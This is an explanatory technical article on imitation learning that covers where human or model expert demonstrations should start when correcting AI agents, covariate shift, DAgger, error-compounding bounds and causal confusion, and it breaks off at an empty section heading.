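# Where human demonstrations should start when correcting an AI agent's mistakes

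## What does it mean to choose where a demonstration starts?

Imitation learning trains an AI system by having it copy an expert. An engineer records somebody doing a job, such as steering a car or folding a towel, and fits a model to the recording instead of writing rules. This is useful because people can often demonstrate a task that they would not know how to program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. In the 1980s, the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University used the method to drive a vehicle from camera images. Developers now also use it to train language-model agents, which work through a task over many turns by running commands, editing files or searching the web.

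Such agents still make mistakes. A person who wants to correct one must first decide whether to demonstrate the whole task from the beginning or take over in a situation that the agent's own actions led to.

### Agents, states and policies

The agent is the AI system in training. The expert supplies the correct behaviour, and is a person unless the text says that a stronger AI model is filling that role. (Researchers also call the agent the student or learner, and the expert the teacher.) The state is the situation in which the agent or expert chooses the next action. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action, or more exactly to a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence produced by following a policy, which consists of a state, an action, the resulting state, the next action, and so on to the end of the attempt.

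*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a person who steers a simulated character past obstacles with a keyboard. At every time step, the computer saves the state (where the character is, which way it faces and what is nearby) together with the person's action. A demonstration is a sequence of these pairs.

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to learn from them. It treats each pair as a labelled example and adjusts the network's parameters, θ, until the policy gives a high probability to what the expert did. For M recorded pairs of a state sⱼ and an action aⱼ, where the actions come from a fixed list, training minimises

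−(1/M) Σⱼ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ)

where π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The sum runs over recorded states and no others. To choose where a demonstration starts is therefore to choose which states get into the sum.

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the agent meets in use. An agent that copies the expert imperfectly reaches states the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and tends to make further mistakes.

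For a robot, the state is roughly the positions of the arm, the cup and the table. For a language-model agent, it has two parts, the environment and the history visible to the model, because the model chooses its next action by reading everything that has happened so far. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) keeps these parts separate and treats the pair as a snapshot from which an expert can continue. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the history alone, meaning the task description plus every earlier action and its result.

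A transcript in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows why the agent's history matters. The agent had to repair a program that ignored part of its configuration file. It spent 29 turns listing, searching and re-reading the same few files without locating the fault. Then a stronger model took over, read a little more, identified the faulty code and fixed it. The agent had only looked at files, so the program had not changed by the takeover. The state was different because the stronger model inherited those 29 turns as its own past.

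### Start, form and end

Anyone who helps an agent partway through a task decides where the help starts, what form it takes and when it ends. These three decisions are easy to confuse because a phrase like "the expert corrects the agent" covers all of them.

A demonstration starts in the state where the expert chooses their first action. This may be the ordinary start, where the task normally begins, or an agent-reached state, which the agent reached through its own earlier actions. Data from states that the current agent reaches through its own actions is called "on-policy" data.

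An expert can correct an agent by either relabelling or takeover. In relabelling, the expert states what the agent should have done, but the agent's own action still determines the next state. DAgger, the classic algorithm in this field, uses relabelling. In a takeover, the expert acts instead of the agent, and the next state follows from the expert's action.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who use a stronger model as the expert in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, observe that feedback along the agent's own path never shows what would have come after the recommended step, because the agent did not take it. Lauffer and colleagues note that if the expert takes over and finishes the job, the software's tests can check the outcome, and the researchers can throw away demonstrations that fail. A single relabelled action cannot be checked this way. Relabelling does have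 the advantage that the agent goes on to run into its own later troubles, and the expert can comment on those as well.

The end is the moment when the expert stops. In a takeover where the agent then resumes, that moment is the handback. Practice varies a good deal:

- In the driving and robot simulations of Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, the expert keeps control until it is safe to return it.
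- Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, whose experts are people operating two-armed robots, have the person complete the current sub-task and then stop the whole attempt, with no handback at all.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues let the agent act for five or ten turns, depending on the task, and then give the expert model at most five.
- Lauffer and colleagues let the expert model run until it submits its repair.

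*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, which again uses a model as the expert, shows most clearly that these are separate settings. It describes each way of collecting data by the turn at which the expert takes over, which attempts qualify for help, and how many turns the expert may continue. An ordinary full demonstration is then a takeover at turn 1 that runs to the end. Separating the settings shows what a fair comparison has to hold fixed. Lauffer and colleagues, for instance, compare an expert who works from the beginning with one who takes over at a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30. In both cases the expert acts directly and continues to the end, so the main difference is where the expert starts. Comparing full demonstrations with single relabelled actions would change all the settings at once, making it impossible to tell which of them had made the difference.

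### Five places to start

| Starting state | How it comes about | What the expert shows from there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | The task begins, and nobody has acted yet | The whole task, by the expert's own route |
| Random agent-reached state | The agent acts for a number of turns drawn by lot | How to continue from some point in the agent's attempt, whether or not anything is wrong |
| State where the agent has failed | The agent acts until a person or a program judges that it has gone wrong | How to get out of trouble and back to the task |
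| Earlier state, after a rewind | The agent fails, and somebody restores the situation from before the failure | What to do at a point where things could still go right |
| State disturbed on purpose | Somebody spoils the situation while the expert is demonstrating | How to cope with a mishap that a person invented |

An agent can do something odd without doing any harm, so "failed" needs a careful definition. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, count a state as a failure only if the agent's own action caused it, the goal is still unmet, continuing the current plan would not meet the goal, and the task can still be rescued. They ran six robot policies in a simulator without interfering, used a vision-language model to find the moment in each video where things went wrong, and recovered the positions of the robot and the objects at that moment. Four human operators then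 recorded 3,184 rescues from 413 of these scenes. Restoring a scene is easy in a simulator, but in a real kitchen or workshop, as Osa and colleagues note, putting a physical system back into a chosen state is often too costly or impossible.

Rewinding and deliberate disturbance both aim to produce useful starting states with less effort or risk. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ordinary full demonstrations on real robots. With disturbance, a second person shifts or turns the objects while the operator works, and with rewinding, the robot reverses its last few seconds of movement before the operator steps in. One reason to rewind is that some failures are hard even for a human operator to recover from. *ARMADA* (2025) gives the example of a mug that misses its holder, drops to the table and lands on its side.

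The rows overlap in some cases. A randomly chosen turn will sometimes be one where the agent failed, and rewinding far enough leads back to the ordinary start.

### The wrong file

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on refunds because of a faulty line in refunds.py. A software agent has 30 turns to find and fix it, where a turn is one action and its result. The agent searches and reads sensibly for seven turns. At turn 8 it edits invoices.py, which contains a similar-looking tax function but no error. It runs the tests, which fail, and then makes a second change to invoices.py on top of the first. A developer watching the agent notices the mistake at turn 12.

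This mistake is realistic, since Lauffer and colleagues include tracing a bug to the wrong file among the mistakes that lead an agent away from the states an expert would visit. The developer could now start a demonstration at turn 1, turn 8 or turn 12, where "turn 8" means the situation just before the agent chose its eighth action.

When the demonstration starts at turn 1, the developer reads the complaint, searches for the refund code, opens refunds.py, repairs it and runs the tests. This teaches a sound order of work from beginning to end, but it includes no example of a codebase with a wrong edit in it. The developer may also go straight to refunds.py and never open invoices.py, which would leave out the choice the agent got wrong. Some of the developer's effort goes into searching and reading, which the agent was already doing well enough.

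If the demonstration starts at turn 8, the developer faces the agent's choice of file, with the agent's own seven turns as the history, and opens refunds.py instead. This start corrects the original error most directly. But the developer only noticed the mistake at turn 12, so somebody has to work out that things went wrong at turn 8 and restore both the code and the history to where they stood just before it. The turn is obvious here, but it may not be when an attempt goes wrong gradually. The demonstration also leaves out everything that follows a wrong edit, so if the agent picks invoices.py again, it will have no example of what to do at turn 9.

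A developer who takes over at turn 12 starts with two bad edits, a failing test and a history full of reasoning about the wrong file. The sensible course is to undo the edits and then repair refunds.py. Hu and colleagues call the first step a recovery segment, in which expert actions bring the agent back to a familiar earlier state, and the second a correction segment, which moves the task forward. A demonstration from turn 12 teaches the agent to abandon a bad line of work and clean up after it. It cannot teach the choice at turn 8, because the expert's first recorded action comes four turns later.

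Zhu and colleagues describe the same gap with a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert steps in just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. They think such delays are common, and their reasons would largely apply to the developer too. People get distracted, small errors may be noticeable only after they accumulate, and an observer who trusts the agent may wait to see whether it corrects itself.

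Relabelling would produce another kind of record. The developer would go through the attempt afterwards and label turn 8 "open refunds.py" and turn 9 "undo that edit". Turns 10 and 11 would get much the same label as turn 9, because the agent still hadn't undone the edit. The labels would cover the original choice and the first step of the clean-up, but not what to do after either one.

### What expert time buys

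People have to choose where demonstrations start because experts can't demonstrate from every kind of state, which Osa and colleagues say would be too expensive and slow. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier project that used 5,345 human demonstrations, about 89 hours in total, to teach a robot to hang up a shirt. When a person operates a robot throughout, an hour of robot data takes at least an hour of human attention, and Wang, Song and colleagues estimate that it usually takes more once setup, resets and human error are included.

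Where a demonstration starts determines which states the expert spends time on. In the robot tasks that Wang, Song and colleagues studied, failures tended to happen at a few delicate moments, such as the last instant of a grasp or an insertion, while reaching for the object was often easy. A full demonstration records the reach every time, which wastes the expert's time unless the agent still needs to learn it. The value of a start therefore depends on what the agent can already do.

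A late start also takes more work than its length suggests, because the expert must first read what the agent has already done. When the expert is a commercial model, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* counts the cost of having it read the agent's whole history before its first action, as well as the cost of any demonstration that the researchers later discard. Similarly, a developer who takes over at turn 12 has to read eleven turns before typing anything.

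Suppose the developer can demonstrate sixty turns, not counting the reading. They could give two full demonstrations of thirty turns each, or take over from the agent twelve times for five turns each. The full demonstrations would cover the whole job twice, both times by the developer's own route. The takeovers could show the agent what to do in twelve different states it had got itself into, but they wouldn't show it how to begin the job.

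## Why do agents trained on expert demonstrations drift into unfamiliar states?

Most supervised learning assumes that a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. For example, how a spam filter classifies one email has no effect on which email arrives next, so a filter that did well on held-out emails will do about as well in use. This assumption fails for agents, because their actions affect the states they encounter next. This causes covariate shift, so a good score on recorded demonstrations doesn't show how an agent will behave when it runs by itself.

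Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car stopping at a yellow light. In recordings of human driving, the previous action predicts the current one almost every time, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A policy that receives its last action as an input therefore learns to repeat it, and it does well on the recordings. On the road, if the policy brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and it brakes again. A language-model agent can fall into the same kind of loop, because its state includes its own earlier actions.

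### How one slip can cost T²e

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wasted step and 0 for a useful one, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The agent's error rate on the expert's states, e, is the chance that the agent would choose differently from the expert at a randomly picked step of a fresh demonstration. A developer can estimate e by testing the agent on demonstrations that were not in its training data.

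Now let the agent run. Until its first error it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert visits and e still applies. Adding up the chance of an error over all T steps gives at most Te for the chance of erring at all. A run without errors costs the same as the expert's. After an error, the agent may be in a state where it has no training, and the worst it can do from there is pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which comes to T at most. So, on average,

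extra cost ≤ Te × T = T²e

With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the agent agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's states. Its chance of slipping at least once is up to 10%, and a slip can add up to 100 to the total cost, so the average extra cost can reach 10. If each error added only one step's cost, the figure would be Te, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound, because there are twice as many chances to slip and twice as many steps that a slip can affect.

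Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a version of the sum in which the agent errs with the same probability at every step. Its first error falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. With the numbers above, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps rather than 10, because the first error, when there is one, comes about halfway through on average. The loss reaches the full T²e only if the errors come early.

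*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a task called CLIFF in which one error can leave the agent in unfamiliar states. At each step, one action keeps the agent on the path and another takes it over the edge. Each step at the bottom adds a penalty of 1, and there is no way back up. The expert never goes over. Suppose the agent goes over with probability 0.1 on the first step and makes no errors after that. Its error rate averaged over 100 steps is only 0.001, but one run in ten incurs a penalty of 100, so the average extra penalty is 10.

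The same thing can happen without a cliff. In LOOP, another of their tasks, the aim is to spend as much time as possible in one good state. A wrong move puts the agent in a state the expert never visits. One right move would bring it back, but the agent has no example of that move and may keep choosing wrongly until the end. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a similar case from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The program errs 0.1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it relies on its own previous output, a mistake carries over to the next item, and Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

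T²e is the worst case for a given error rate. It doesn't show that a sensible learner would make errors in such damaging places. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on the example Ross and Bagnell used in 2010, behaviour cloning would match the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) examines conditions under which behaviour cloning can avoid the T² penalty.

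### DAgger

If the problem is that the agent has no training in the states it reaches, the developer can let it reach them and ask the expert what to do there. Ross and Bagnell's simplest version of this trains a separate policy for each step. The developer trains a policy for step 1, runs it to see which states turn up at step 2, gets the expert's actions for those states, trains a policy for step 2, and repeats the process through the last step. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will meet. But a 100-step task needs 100 policies trained in sequence, and nothing is usable until the last one is ready.

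DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published the following year, gets a similar effect with one policy:

1. The expert demonstrates the whole task a number of times, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy runs from the ordinary start. At each step, the expert's action goes through with probability β, and otherwise the agent's does.
3. The expert labels every state visited in the run with the action they would have taken, whether or not that action went through.
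4. The developer adds these labelled states to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. The developer trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.
6. After N rounds, the developer tests the policies from all the rounds and keeps the best.

The mixing parameter β is 1 in the first round, so the expert chooses every action. After that it can shrink gradually, for instance by half each round, or drop straight to 0. At β = 0, the policy chooses every action and DAgger uses the expert only to relabel the states it visits. Shrinking β gradually helps because the first few policies are bad and reach states that a better policy would never reach. An occasional expert action keeps the run in more useful states. The theory only requires the average of β over the rounds to approach 0.

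In the refund example, the first round would consist of the developer's own full repairs. In the second, the agent makes its wrong edit at turn 8 and continues to turn 30, and the developer relabels every turn. By the third round, the retrained agent may undo the edit promptly and then get stuck on something else, such as a test that fails for an unrelated reason, and the developer labels that. The new data therefore cover the agent's current mistakes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still describes the advantage of interactive methods as letting the agent see, during training, the states it will meet in use.

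### What a mistake costs to repair

Suppose a policy errs with probability e in the states it reaches when it runs alone. Ross and colleagues proved that, over T steps, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most u·T·e, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert chooses every action after it.

The proof compares a series of runs in which the agent takes the first t steps and the expert finishes, with t going from 0, where the expert does the whole task, to T, where the agent does. Raising t by one changes the result only if the agent picks a wrong action at the added step. Because the expert takes over immediately afterwards, that mistake does at most u damage. The chance of a wrong action is e on average, so each added step does at most ue damage on average, and all T steps together do at most u·T·e.

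With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.1u, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. Suppose we measure performance in the refund example by the number of wasted turns. A wrong edit wastes one turn and an expert needs one more to undo it, so u is 2 and the bound is 0.2. In LOOP, the expert returns to the good state after one move. If a typical mistake took the expert 20 steps to correct, the bound would be 2, still a fifth of the bound for behaviour cloning.

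The advantage disappears on the cliff because the expert can't climb back up either, so u is close to 100 and the bound is back to about 10. A software agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database is in the same position. Swamy and colleagues proved that on tasks like this, a fixed error rate in just one state can produce a loss that grows with T², even when the expert can label any state. For the loss to grow only in proportion to T, the agent's error rate would have to fall as tasks got longer.

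Rajaraman and colleagues reached a similar result by studying how error depends on the amount of data. They compared a learner given N full demonstrations with one that could consult the expert throughout N runs of its own. In the worst case, both can fall short of the expert's performance by an amount on the order of ST²/N, where S is the number of possible states. Some states are so rare that they don't turn up in N runs of either kind, and an agent that later meets one has to guess. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) likewise notes that DAgger's bound falls back to the one for behaviour cloning when mistakes are hard enough to recover from.

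When choosing where to start a demonstration, whether the agent can recover from an error therefore matters at least as much as how often it errs. If the agent falls off a cliff and can't get back up, labels from the bottom are useless. The agent needs to be more accurate at the top, and the expert's own demonstrations already cover those states.

### What "no-regret" means

The u·T·e bound applies to any policy that rarely errs in the states it visits. It isn't obvious that DAgger finds such a policy, because each retraining changes the policy and therefore the states it visits. To show that it does, Ross and colleagues drew on online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing conditions.

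A commuter picks a route every morning and finds out in the evening how long each route would have taken. After 100 days the commuter has averaged 32 minutes, and the best single route, used every day, would have averaged 30, so the average regret is 2 minutes. A no-regret method chooses routes so that this gap shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the traffic does. This is a modest standard because the comparison is with one fixed route, so a commuter with no regret still gets to work late if every route is slow.

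In DAgger, a round corresponds to a day and a policy to a route. The loss for a round is how often the policy disagrees with the expert on the states visited in that round, or a smooth stand-in for that rate. Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all past rounds, which online-learning researchers call "follow the leader". This method has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl as the policy's parameters move away from their best values. Neural networks don't meet that condition, but *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) notes that such methods have often worked well with them anyway.

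Let e be the lowest error rate that any single policy achieves on the pooled states from all N rounds. No-regret means that the policies DAgger used, each measured on its own round's states, had an average error of at most e plus a gap that shrinks as N grows. At least one of these policies must do no worse than the average, so its error on its own states is about e or less, and its extra cost is at most u·T·e plus a constant that doesn't grow with T.

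This guarantee holds for some policy in the sequence, but not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends by testing them all. The number of rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to uT, assuming unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs more rounds.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

In 2011, Ross and colleagues ran experiments with small linear models that took coarse image features as input. The experiments are dated, but they show clearly how agents trained on expert demonstrations drift into unfamiliar states.

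In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each image while a program learned to steer around a track floating in space. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 images. Behaviour cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none of them showed how to get back from the edge. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly blends the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, which is far fewer rounds than a literal reading of the theorem would suggest for a lap of 1,000 steps.

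For Super Mario Bros., a planning program with full access to the game's internal state stood in for a human expert, and policies were scored by how far Mario got through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Cloned policies stopped improving here too, often because Mario was stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario pressed up against one. DAgger collected those states because its own policies got stuck in them. It averaged 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when β, the expert's chance of acting at each step, halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the small difference arose because early runs without the expert produced a lot of data from the same few spots, while an occasional expert action freed Mario to reach other difficult states. Learning was much slower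 when β fell by only a tenth each round, which kept the expert acting more often.

In the handwriting test, the known correct letters took the place of an expert. A program read about 6,600 words one letter at a time and could use its guess at the previous letter. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as an input, which corresponds to behaviour cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, as expected when a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

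The kart result is the most relevant to human experts. More demonstrations from the ordinary start did not reduce the kart's falls off the track, but labelling the same amount of data from states the agent reached eliminated them. However, the experiment used only one track, and the agent could recover from falls because the game put the kart back in the middle of the road.

### Where the guarantee gives out

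Comparing 10 with 0.1u may make DAgger look better than it is, because the two error rates are measured on different states. For behaviour cloning, e is the error rate on states the expert visits, while for DAgger it is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states the agent visited, including some that only its worst early versions would reach. The right actions in those states may be harder to learn. If the best policy errs on a fifth of the pooled states, then with T = 100 and u = 2 DAgger's bound is 40, and an accurate clone with a bound of 10 would have been better.

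A policy can also do well on average over the pool but badly in the situations that matter most. Lee and colleagues give the example of a car trained on both easy lane-following and dangerous near-collisions, which could still be bad at avoiding collisions. They argue for a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best possible one on that policy's own states. No method can guarantee low dynamic regret in general, so such guarantees need an extra assumption about how smoothly the states change as the policy changes.

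Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, showed that when that change is too abrupt, keeping the last policy can go badly wrong. Developers often skip the final testing and keep this policy, which was trained on the most data, and this seems to work well in practice. In Cheng and Boots's two-step counterexample, the agent must pick one number and use it at both steps. The target at step 2 is ten times the number the agent plays at step 1, and the penalty is the squared distance between that target and the number it plays at step 2, so zero is a perfect choice.

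If the agent starts at 1, the target is 10, and the expert advises playing 10 at step 2. The agent retrains and plays 10, which moves the target to 100. It then plays 55, the average of 10 and 100, and the target moves to 550. The average of 10, 100 and 550 is 220, so the agent plays 220 next. The expert's advice is correct in every round, yet the cost rises from 81 for the first policy to almost four million for the fourth. This is the sequence for AggreVaTe, a generalisation of DAgger that takes later costs into account. Plain DAgger would also copy the expert's zero at step 1, and with squared error its sequence would be 1, 5, 15, 35, which grows more slowly but still without limit.

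The 2011 theorem still holds here, but it gives no useful guarantee. No single number fits 10, 100 and 550, so the best policy on the pooled data has a huge error even though a perfect policy exists. The best policy in the sequence is the one the agent started with.

The sequence of policies converges if a stability constant is below 1. This constant compares how strongly a change of policy changes the states the agent visits with how sharply the training loss curves. When the constant is above 1, the policies get worse without limit on some tasks. In the two-step task, it is 10.

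Cheng and Boots propose two fixes. One is to keep β above 0 permanently, so that the expert always takes some of the actions. For the two-step task, their formula puts the expert's share at about 95%. The other is to add demonstrations from the expert's own states to the training data in every round, which stabilizes the policy while it learns from its mistakes. In this task, the demonstrations would need more than nine times the weight of the agent's own data. Both figures are extreme because the task was designed to be unstable, and a more stable task would need less. Even so, they are a reason for developers to keep some full demonstrations in the training data when the expert spends most of their time on states the agent reached.

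## When are demonstrations from ordinary starts enough?

The T²e bound takes the agent's error rate, e, as given, but a developer planning to collect data wants to know how good the agent will be after a certain number of demonstrations. A longer task gives the agent more chances to make mistakes, but each demonstration of it also contains more examples, so e may fall as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under some assumptions, the number of full demonstrations an agent needs doesn't depend on the task's length.

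### Counting runs instead of steps

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The agent's network could, with the right parameters, reproduce the expert's policy exactly. This is called realizability.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- One network chooses the actions at every step, so a longer task doesn't by itself mean more to learn.
- The total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and some maximum R. For a task that the agent either passes or fails, R is 1.

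Training uses the behaviour-cloning loss described earlier, known as the logarithmic loss. Let N be the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of different policies the network could turn into. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

The number of steps, T, doesn't appear. The older analysis gave a bound about T times as large.

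Counting runs instead of steps gives a bound on the agent's average loss. A run contains a disagreement if the agent and the expert would choose differently in at least one of its states. Let p be the probability of this when the expert acts. The probability is also p when the agent acts, because a run without a disagreement unfolds the same way whoever is in control. Such runs have the same total probability in both cases, and so do the runs with a disagreement. We can therefore use the expert's runs to estimate how often the agent will depart from the expert in its own runs. A run with a departure loses at most R, so the average loss is at most Rp.

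The more demonstrations a policy matches, the less often it is likely to disagree with the expert. A candidate policy that would disagree with the expert in a fraction p of runs has a (1 − p)^N chance of matching N demonstrations from beginning to end. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 99% chance that every candidate matching all the demonstrations would disagree with the expert in fewer than 1.9% of runs, regardless of how long the runs are.

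This is compatible with T²e. In the CLIFF task, the agent went over the edge in one run out of ten and a fall adds 100 to the loss, so p is 0.1, R is 100, and Rp gives the same loss of 10. The new result is about how quickly p decreases as demonstrations accumulate.

If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. DAgger's comparable bound is on the order of u·T·ln|Π|/N, which is no better unless u, the number of points lost in repairing the worst mistake, is much less than one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also describes a task with two states and two actions in which u is only 1. It proves that every learner can lose on the order of T/N points on this task, even one that consults the expert throughout its own runs. Under these assumptions, agent-reached states have no general advantage over the same number of full demonstrations.

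The experiments used trained networks as experts and gave the learners the same architecture, which guaranteed realizability. A simulated stick figure walking for 50 to 500 steps came equally close to its expert at every length. On longer runs, an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider did slightly better and a car dodging obstacles did slightly worse. A small language model closing sequences of brackets did clearly worse as the number of symbols rose from 10 to 40. The longer sequences required a more complicated policy, so ln|Π| grew with length. Long tasks for language-model agents are probably more like closing brackets than walking, because a longer job usually involves new kinds of decisions.

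Two of the assumptions matter little for deciding where demonstrations should start. If each step has its own policy instead of sharing one network, the T² penalty returns and DAgger helps, but few developers train policies this way. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, the error can shrink as 1/√N instead of 1/N, but interactive learners face the same slowdown.

### An agent that can't copy the expert

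Realizability fails when the agent's network is too small or when the agent lacks information that the expert uses. If even the best available policy errs at rate e on the expert's states, behaviour cloning can lose R·T·e, however many demonstrations it gets. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals T and the loss is again T²e.

How much this matters depends on which states the expert visits. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, using the example of a drone learning to fly through a forest. In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, so enough data fixes its errors. In the hard regime, it can't, and its errors lead to states that the expert never visits. More full demonstrations don't help, so the agent has to consult the expert during its own runs.

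Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime, where the network can't copy the expert exactly but the expert does occasionally visit every state the agent reaches. If the agent is at most C times as likely as the expert to be in any given state, its error rate on its own states is at most Ce, and the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most

min(T·C·u·e, T²e)

With T = 100, e = 0.001, u = 2 and C = 10, this comes to 2 instead of 10. Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a method that can remove C from the bound without further help from the expert. ALICE runs the agent in a simulator to find which demonstrated states the agent visits most, then gives those states more weight in training.

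They suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications, but their experiments don't establish this. On seven standard simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations from trained networks, plain behaviour cloning mostly scored close to the expert. For example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 on a hopping task, and 4,605 against the expert's 4,487 on a running task. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show how errors compound. A skilled human demonstrator may well leave C infinite, as in the kart experiment.

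An agent too simple to copy an expert may still be able to judge which actions are good. The expert's value function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on. In the refund example, the developer might run the tests from the command line on some days and from the editor on others. To copy the developer, an agent has to predict which one the developer will use, but the value function gives both actions the same score.

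Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that interaction lets an agent get by with the simpler object. Their algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time:

1. The agent uses the policies it has already learned to reach step t, and the expert names the right action in the states it finds there.
2. From a set of candidate value functions, the algorithm picks the one that makes the expert's actions look most superior to the agent's.
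3. The agent shifts probability towards the actions that this value function rates highly.
4. After many repetitions of the last two steps, the algorithm averages the resulting policies and moves on to step t + 1.

An agent that does nearly as well as the expert under the least favourable candidate also does so under the true value function, provided that this is among the candidates. If |𝒬| is the number of candidates and A the number of possible actions, OVI gets within ε of the expert's reward after a number of expert queries on the order of

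T⁵R⁴ · ln A · ln(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The powers are too steep to serve as a practical estimate. What matters is that |Π| is gone, so the expert's policy can be as complicated as it likes.

Viano and colleagues prove that, even for tasks two steps long with only two candidate value functions, any method limited to recorded full demonstrations needs on the order of X/ε of them in the worst case, where X is the number of states. An agent that earns the expert's reward by a different route passes through states where the recordings don't show what to do.

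The tests of OVI used a simplified form, with one policy for all steps, on four simulated control tasks. The experts were trained networks with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI stayed ahead at every size. DAgger's decline shows that training on states the agent reaches isn't enough if the agent still has to copy actions it can't represent.

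### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example much like the car at the yellow light. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, so it learns to brake when the indicator is on. The paper calls this causal misidentification, because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause. The same network drives well if the dashboard is masked.

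To test the idea, they added the previous action to the agent's input in five simulated tasks with computer-generated demonstrations. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the agent that could see this number was better at predicting the actions in new demonstrations but played worse. They also cite a driving study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which adding the car's past positions to the input improved the predictions but raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

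Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset it should use. One way is to ask the expert about the states where the choice of subset most changes the network's action. On two of the tasks, this took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one and tens of thousands on the other for similar results. It didn't work on the Atari games, where they had to run the network with different subsets and compare the scores instead.

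Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. In causal inference, the concern is a hidden factor that influences both what the agent sees and what the expert does. Nothing was hidden in these experiments, so with unlimited data covering every situation, behaviour cloning would learn to ignore the light. On their account, the network relies on a shortcut because it has too little data or the wrong architecture, and ordinary covariate shift explains the rest of the failure. They report that behaviour cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated such experiments with better training and different networks.

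The results of de Haan and colleagues partly support this. In some tasks the confused agent caught up when it had many more demonstrations, though in others it never did. Spencer and colleagues seem right that there is no hidden cause here. But ordinary driving is unlikely to provide "unlimited data covering every situation", because the light comes on every time the driver brakes. The useful examples are those in which the light is on but braking is wrong, and an agent produces them as soon as it brakes by mistake. The states an agent reaches are therefore a good source of data whichever diagnosis is correct.

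Both sides accept that hidden information is a separate case. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study experts who act on information missing from the recording, as when a developer opens refunds.py because a colleague mentioned it over lunch. They prove that recordings can fail to distinguish the best possible policy from the worst when the missing fact affects which outcomes are good but not how the environment responds, and when how often it holds may differ between the demonstrations and use. More demonstrations of the same kind can't fix this, and their solution is to give the agent a reward signal as well.

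### An expert who slips

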